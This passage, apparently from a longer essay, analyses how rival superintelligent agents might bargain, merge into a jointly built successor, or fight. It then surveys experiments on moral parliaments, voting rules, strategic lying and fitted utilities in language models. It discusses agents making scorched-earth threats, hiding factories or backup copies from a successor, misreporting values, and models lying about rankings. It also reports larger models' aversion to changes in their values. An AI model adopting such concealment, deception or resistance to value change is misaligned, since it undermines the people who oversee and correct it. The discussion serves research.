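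An agent can also improve its position by making war worse for its rival. In the passage reproduced on LessWrong, Alexander worries that a losing superintelligence might adopt a scorched-earth strategy, which in the worst case might destroy the universe. Suppose Q could ruin half of whatever P would win. War would then be worth only 0.30 to P, so P would accept less favourable compromises. The agents could refuse to count threats that exist only to extract concessions, and calculate the value of war without them. But they would have to agree on which weapons were threats and which were ordinary defences, and an agent that gained from confusing the two would have no reason to help.

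### Making a deal that lasts

P and Q also need a way to enforce their deals. An agreement to give P its way today and Q its way tomorrow is worth little to Q if P will be stronger by then.

Dai's proposal that the agents jointly build a successor handles this better than a treaty, because both agents can check the new system as they build it. They would do best to choose among finished designs with fixed goals, because a standing parliament inside the successor would bring back the risk that the stronger party votes to exclude the other.

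The handover is the dangerous part of merging because if P transfers its resources first, Q can keep its own. The agents could take turns transferring small amounts, so that neither ever risks much, or let the successor take control of both sides' forces at the same moment. Neither method reveals a hidden factory or a backup copy of Q on a distant probe. The successor can protect itself by remaining stronger than anything a party could plausibly have hidden, but the resources it uses for this reduce the gains from merging.

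A lottery needs its own safeguards. Each agent could submit a secret random number in a sealed digital form that it can't change later, and the two numbers together would decide between a and d, so neither agent could rig the draw alone. But the agent that revealed its number second would know the result first and might refuse to reveal it after a loss. The agreement would have to count refusal as losing, and something would still have to enforce that.

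### A rule that both sides can read

Bostrom's trick, in which the delegates expect a lottery but the option with the most votes wins, works only if they don't know the real rule.

Suppose b is worth 0.7 to both P and Q. If they believe the lottery will decide the outcome, P expects 0.6 and Q expects 0.4, so both gain by voting for b, and b wins. If P finds out that the option with the most votes will win, it votes for a and gets it. Real agents would want to inspect the voting program before trusting it with their future, and they would then discover that there is no lottery. Adding dummy bills to give delegates more votes to trade fails for the same reason.

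P and Q therefore have to be willing to hold the lottery. Heitzig and Simmons's two-ballot rule is less wasteful because it uses the lottery only if the agents propose different designs as the consensus. If both propose b, they get b without any deception.

Under the rule, the agents still have no strategy that is best whatever the other does. If both prefer several compromises to the lottery, each should propose whichever one the other proposes. An agent that can visibly commit first can insist on the compromise that suits it best. If both commit to different compromises at the same time, they get the lottery.

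## Parliaments and voting rules tried in AI systems

Researchers have built versions of several of these rules, first for programs that learn by trial and error and later for large language models. Their experiments give good evidence that a computer can carry out such a rule, and some evidence that agents using one will reach an agreement. A value handshake depends on agents with opposed goals adopting the rule and keeping to the result, and this has barely been tested. No published experiment appears to have had rival agents merge under any of these rules.

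### Moral theories that learn to vote

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, replaced the usual single reward with separate scores for utilitarianism and deontology. They used four small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which the program can divert the trolley or, in some versions, push a large man onto the track. The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed, while the deontological score counts only the people the program itself harms.

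In their first scheme, *Nash voting*, a separate learner votes on behalf of each theory. The learners have equal budgets to spend on votes for or against actions, and each theory's credence multiplies its votes. The scheme is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no voter gains by changing strategy alone, and not after the Nash bargaining solution.

Under Nash voting, the stakes did not affect the outcome of the classic dilemma, where diverting the trolley harms one person instead of X people. The theory with more credence won however large X was, because both learners used their whole vote budgets on the only decision they had. The stakes had some effect when the program faced two dilemmas in a row without knowing the second X in advance, because each learner saved votes if the first dilemma had low stakes for it.

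The scheme also failed to compromise. In another world, the program had three options with these values.

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never diverted the trolley, because the learner with more credence could always outvote the other. When the learners had instead trained without knowing who their opponent would be, Nash voting sometimes diverted it, so tactical voting was part of the cause.

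In variance voting, the second scheme, theories can't vote tactically because the program casts their votes according to their rescaled values. This scheme readily chose the compromise, which was to divert the trolley. If we calculate the variance for this choice alone, with ten people on the track, diverting wins whenever utilitarianism has between 23% and 88% of the credence. The Borda rule would never choose this option, because the two theories rank the options in opposite orders.

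Variance voting also responded to the stakes, because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over all the situations the program might encounter. A theory therefore voted more strongly on choices that mattered more than usual to it. Rescaling each choice separately would have removed differences in stakes when there were only two options, as it did in Gustafsson's case.

Its weakness, which Nash voting did not share, was that irrelevant options could change its decisions. In the last world, the program could also trigger a "doomsday" worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. Doomsday was never the preferred option under either theory, but adding it often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. For a single choice with five people on the track, the program diverts the trolley if utilitarianism has just over 50% of the credence without the doomsday option,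 but the threshold rises to about 89% with it. Deleting the option solves this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman did not see how to do the same in more complex ones.

These results show that a program can carry out both schemes in small worlds, given theories with cardinal values. Variance voting depends on the experimenters knowing those values, which rival agents could misreport. Nash voting allows for self-interested voters, but its training often failed to settle. Ecoffet and Lehman also wondered whether a learner might steer the program into situations that make its opponents use up their budgets, but did not test this.

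### Survey answers and charity budgets

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, built a moral parliament from human judgements in the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failing brakes should hit. They measured how often the choices of the 51,122 respondents who had answered all 13 dilemmas followed each of six principles, three utilitarian and three deontological. These frequencies determined how many of the parliament's 100 seats each principle received. The parliament then decided the dilemmas by majority vote, the Borda rule or My Favourite Theory.

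The researchers counted how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. The Borda rule seemed to do best on average, but the counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of about one principle. They did not claim that it was significantly better, partly because the result depended on how they formulated the principles. They left out virtue ethics because they could not formalise it well.

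A more basic limitation of the study is that every dilemma had two options, and with two options the Borda rule is just majority voting. The main difference here was that delegates whose principle favoured neither option could give both zero points. The comparison therefore provides some evidence about abstention, but none about whether equal steps are a good way to assign points to a ranking.

Averaging answers from different dilemmas is also risky. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that many methods of combining moral preferences across contexts violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the result to respect unanimous preferences. The paper compares this failure to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

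Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, offers a wider choice of rules in its Moral Parliament Tool, which helps donors divide a budget. Users choose worldviews and decide how many delegates each gets. A worldview is a set of scores for how much different things matter, such as animals, future people, pleasure, justice and avoiding risk. The tool combines these scores with the features of 19 hypothetical projects to calculate each project's value under each worldview.

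The team modelled the effective altruism community to see how much the rule matters, using a 2019 survey of its members as a rough guide. Two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. All the delegates chose among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

| Rule | Recommended budget |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Projects on catastrophic risks |
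| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A spread across causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Each worldview spends its own share | A very wide spread |
| Nash bargaining | A very wide spread |

The same delegates can thus recommend one project or many, depending on the rule. The rules also responded differently when the team increased the scale of one project, which raises awareness of existential threats, by a factor of ten: MEC and Nash bargaining came to favour it, but approval voting did not. Changing the unit in which a worldview measures value does not affect the result of Nash bargaining, but changing one project's value relative to the others can.

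The reliability of the budgets depends on the scores behind them, which the team found hard to agree on. The tool also gives every worldview a numerical utility, including the Kantian one, so it does not show how a party with only a ranking would fare. Rethink Priorities warns that deontologists may have other kinds of preferences and might behave differently in a parliament.

### Language models as delegates

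*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests that a moral parliament could also guide an AI's own decisions. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) presents a design in which each delegate consists of three language models. One writes an answer that fits the delegate's theory, another revises the other delegates' answers, and a third scores answers from 0 to 1. After all the revisions, the answer with the highest credence-weighted score wins, which amounts to maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) on a shared scale.

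The team tested only the scoring, not negotiation or voting among delegates. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 examples of answers to moral questions, with human scores for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then asked them to score 20 more. The models' total squared error was 35% to 72% lower than when they gave one score for all three theories, without examples. But the comparison was unfair, because a single score can't match three different human scores. In one of the examples, the human scores for a lie that prevents harm were 0, 1 and 0.3, so even the best single score has a squared error of 0.53, while three separate scores could have none. The test also doesn't show whether the gain came from separating the theories or from the examples.

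In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had language models play two panels of characters who debated and voted on how to ration ventilators. Each character had its own ethical view or stake in the decision. Both panels favoured a weighted lottery, but the voting coalitions shifted when Zohny replaced two of the characters. The new members may have made good arguments, or characters played by language models may be easily swayed, but two debates are too few to tell.

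Discussion among identical language models can change their moral judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas to judge alone or in groups. After six rounds of discussion, groups of identical agents approved of harming a few people for the greater good more often than single models did. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, splitting a theory between more delegates does not change the vote totals as long as the delegates' views stay the same. If the delegates are language models, the number of copies could affect those views.

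*Digital Pantheon* (2026) uses political parties instead of moral theories. It steers models to follow Belgian party manifestos, has them negotiate a coalition agreement, and compares that agreement with the one the real parties adopted. The comparison tests whether the negotiations are realistic, not whether each party would accept the result.

### Groups that vote and bargain

Language models reach agreements easily, but the agreements are often poor. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models acted as buyers and sellers in 160 bargaining tasks. Claude's deals came within a small margin of the Pareto frontier in 21.2% of tasks and GPT-5.4's in 14.5%. For each model, only about 8% of tasks ended in a deal that was also fair, defined as one where the product of the two sides' shares of the possible gains was at least 0.20. On the frontier, each side needs at least about 28% of the gains to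 meet that standard. The study used this product, called the Nash product, to grade the deals and did not test agents that follow the Nash solution. A program that knew both sides' values could have calculated an efficient deal every time.

Agreement may also come from conformity. *L-MAD* (2026) compared voting and consensus in groups of models that debated legal problems. Consensus generally gave better answers with models of 30 billion parameters or more, but voting did better with models of about 8 billion, which tended to adopt the first or dominant argument even when it was wrong. The agents were all trying to find the right answer, so the results don't show how well either method settles a conflict of values.

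*NomicLaw* (2025) had models propose rules, argue for them and vote. On average, agents changed their vote between consecutive rounds 58% of the time, and 72% of the time when the group contained different models. These changes might reflect persuasion, but they would make it hard for an agent to rely on a promised vote.

Majority rule among models can also produce the exclusion that the theory predicts. In one simulation in *LLM Economist* (2025), three agents elected one of themselves each year to set taxes. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off, though in principle it could have offered one of the others a better deal. In another simulation, changes of leadership raised welfare, so exclusion can happen, but these simulations don't establish how often it does.

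If two agents ask a model to find a fair compromise instead of voting, they leave the choice of rule to the model. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave GPT, Claude and Qwen models the same 600 sets of conflicting preferences in each of two experiments, without specifying a rule. The models' choices matched a rule labelled ADD in 79% (GPT), 53% (Claude) and 81% (Qwen) of cases in the first experiment, and in 58%, 41% and 86% in the second. Nearly all the other choices matched a single rival rule. Agents that disagreed about the rule would therefore have reason to disagree about which model should mediate.

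There is less evidence on strategic voting. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test with 600 small elections, half of which allow a voter to gain by misreporting their preferences. They found no peer-reviewed study of how often language models discover such opportunities in tests of this kind, and their paper reports no results for language models. A random ballot improves the voter's result in 22% of the elections where an improvement is possible. The rate is 13% under the Borda rule and 30% under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices.

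In a related setting, models sometimes benefit from lying about their rankings. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents report preferences over possible partners to procedures that matched them. Agents that lied often got partners they preferred under the Boston mechanism, which is known to be easy to manipulate, but lying often made them worse off under a more complicated procedure. Agents may therefore lie even under a rule that is hard to manipulate if they misjudge it.

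### Whether models' choices fit a cardinal utility

Which rules are available depends on what the agents' preferences contain. *Utility Engineering* gave 23 models repeated choices between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. To turn the choices into numbers, the researchers assumed that each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

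P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. If the two variances add up to 1, a model that chooses x 84% of the time has a utility gap of 1 between x and y, and one that chooses it 98% of the time has a gap of 2.

The sizes of these gaps come from how consistently the model chooses, which need not match how much better one outcome is. An agent with a perfectly reliable ranking would always choose the better outcome, however small the difference, so the gaps could not be inferred from its choices. A good fit to pairwise choices is therefore evidence of a ranking, but only weak evidence of the cardinal utility that Nash bargaining or MEC needs.

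Lotteries provide a better test. The researchers used a model's choices to estimate its utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared this with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The difference was smaller in more capable models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. These results suggest that larger models come closer to maximising expected utility, but not that any does so exactly.

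Later tests had mixed results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports near-perfect completeness for most models and transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1. But the models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding or removing an option can change how they choose between the others. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though substantially fewer when models reasoned for longer. In Wasson and colleagues' moral comparisons, the best-performing model, GPT-5.2, made choices that fitted a single ranking in 10 of 12 sets but met the stricter nine-in-ten standard in only 6.

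Ford and colleagues found that models' numerical answers are inconsistent about the sizes of the gaps in value between options. If a model estimates that someone would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $50 to switch from the second to the first.

Together, these studies suggest that many recent models can rank familiar outcomes and have, at best, approximate cardinal utilities. Even these utilities may not be stable, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. An agent could merge based on one utility function and have a different one after an update. The fitted utilities also can't be compared between models, because each model's scale has its own zero and unit.

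A model may not endorse the utilities fitted to it. Those fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but *Utility Engineering* notes that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

### Adopting a rule and keeping to it

Most of the bargaining experiments assign the agents their goals. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), for example, the prompt gives each agent a private score for every option on five issues. One agent proposes a complete deal, the others vote, and the first deal to pass is final. This design can show whether agents find an agreement, but not whether they would have chosen the voting rule themselves or would honour a deal they could break.

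*AgentCity* (2026) criticises an earlier comparison of voting methods among language models for testing only sincere agents. That comparison had no strategic voting, hostile blocs or repeated games with economic stakes. AgentCity's design allows for hostile agents and uses a blockchain to enforce decisions, so the agents would still rely on outside enforcement.

Current models may also be poor stand-ins for rivals such as a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser, because the models' goals conflict less. *Utility Engineering* found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, perhaps because their training data overlap.

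In the same study, larger models were more averse to futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed, when the reversal was severe. This aversion could be an obstacle to merging, which also requires an agent to accept a successor with different values. However, the models were only choosing between descriptions, and the researchers say the results do not show that present models actively resist changes to their values. The models also got nothing in return for the change, whereas a merging agent would avoid a war.

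A direct test would need agents trained to pursue different goals, each controlling resources the other wanted. They would have to be able to read the proposed rule, reject it and fight over the resources instead. If they merged, the experiment would have to continue after the handover and give at least one of them a chance to gain by breaking the agreement.
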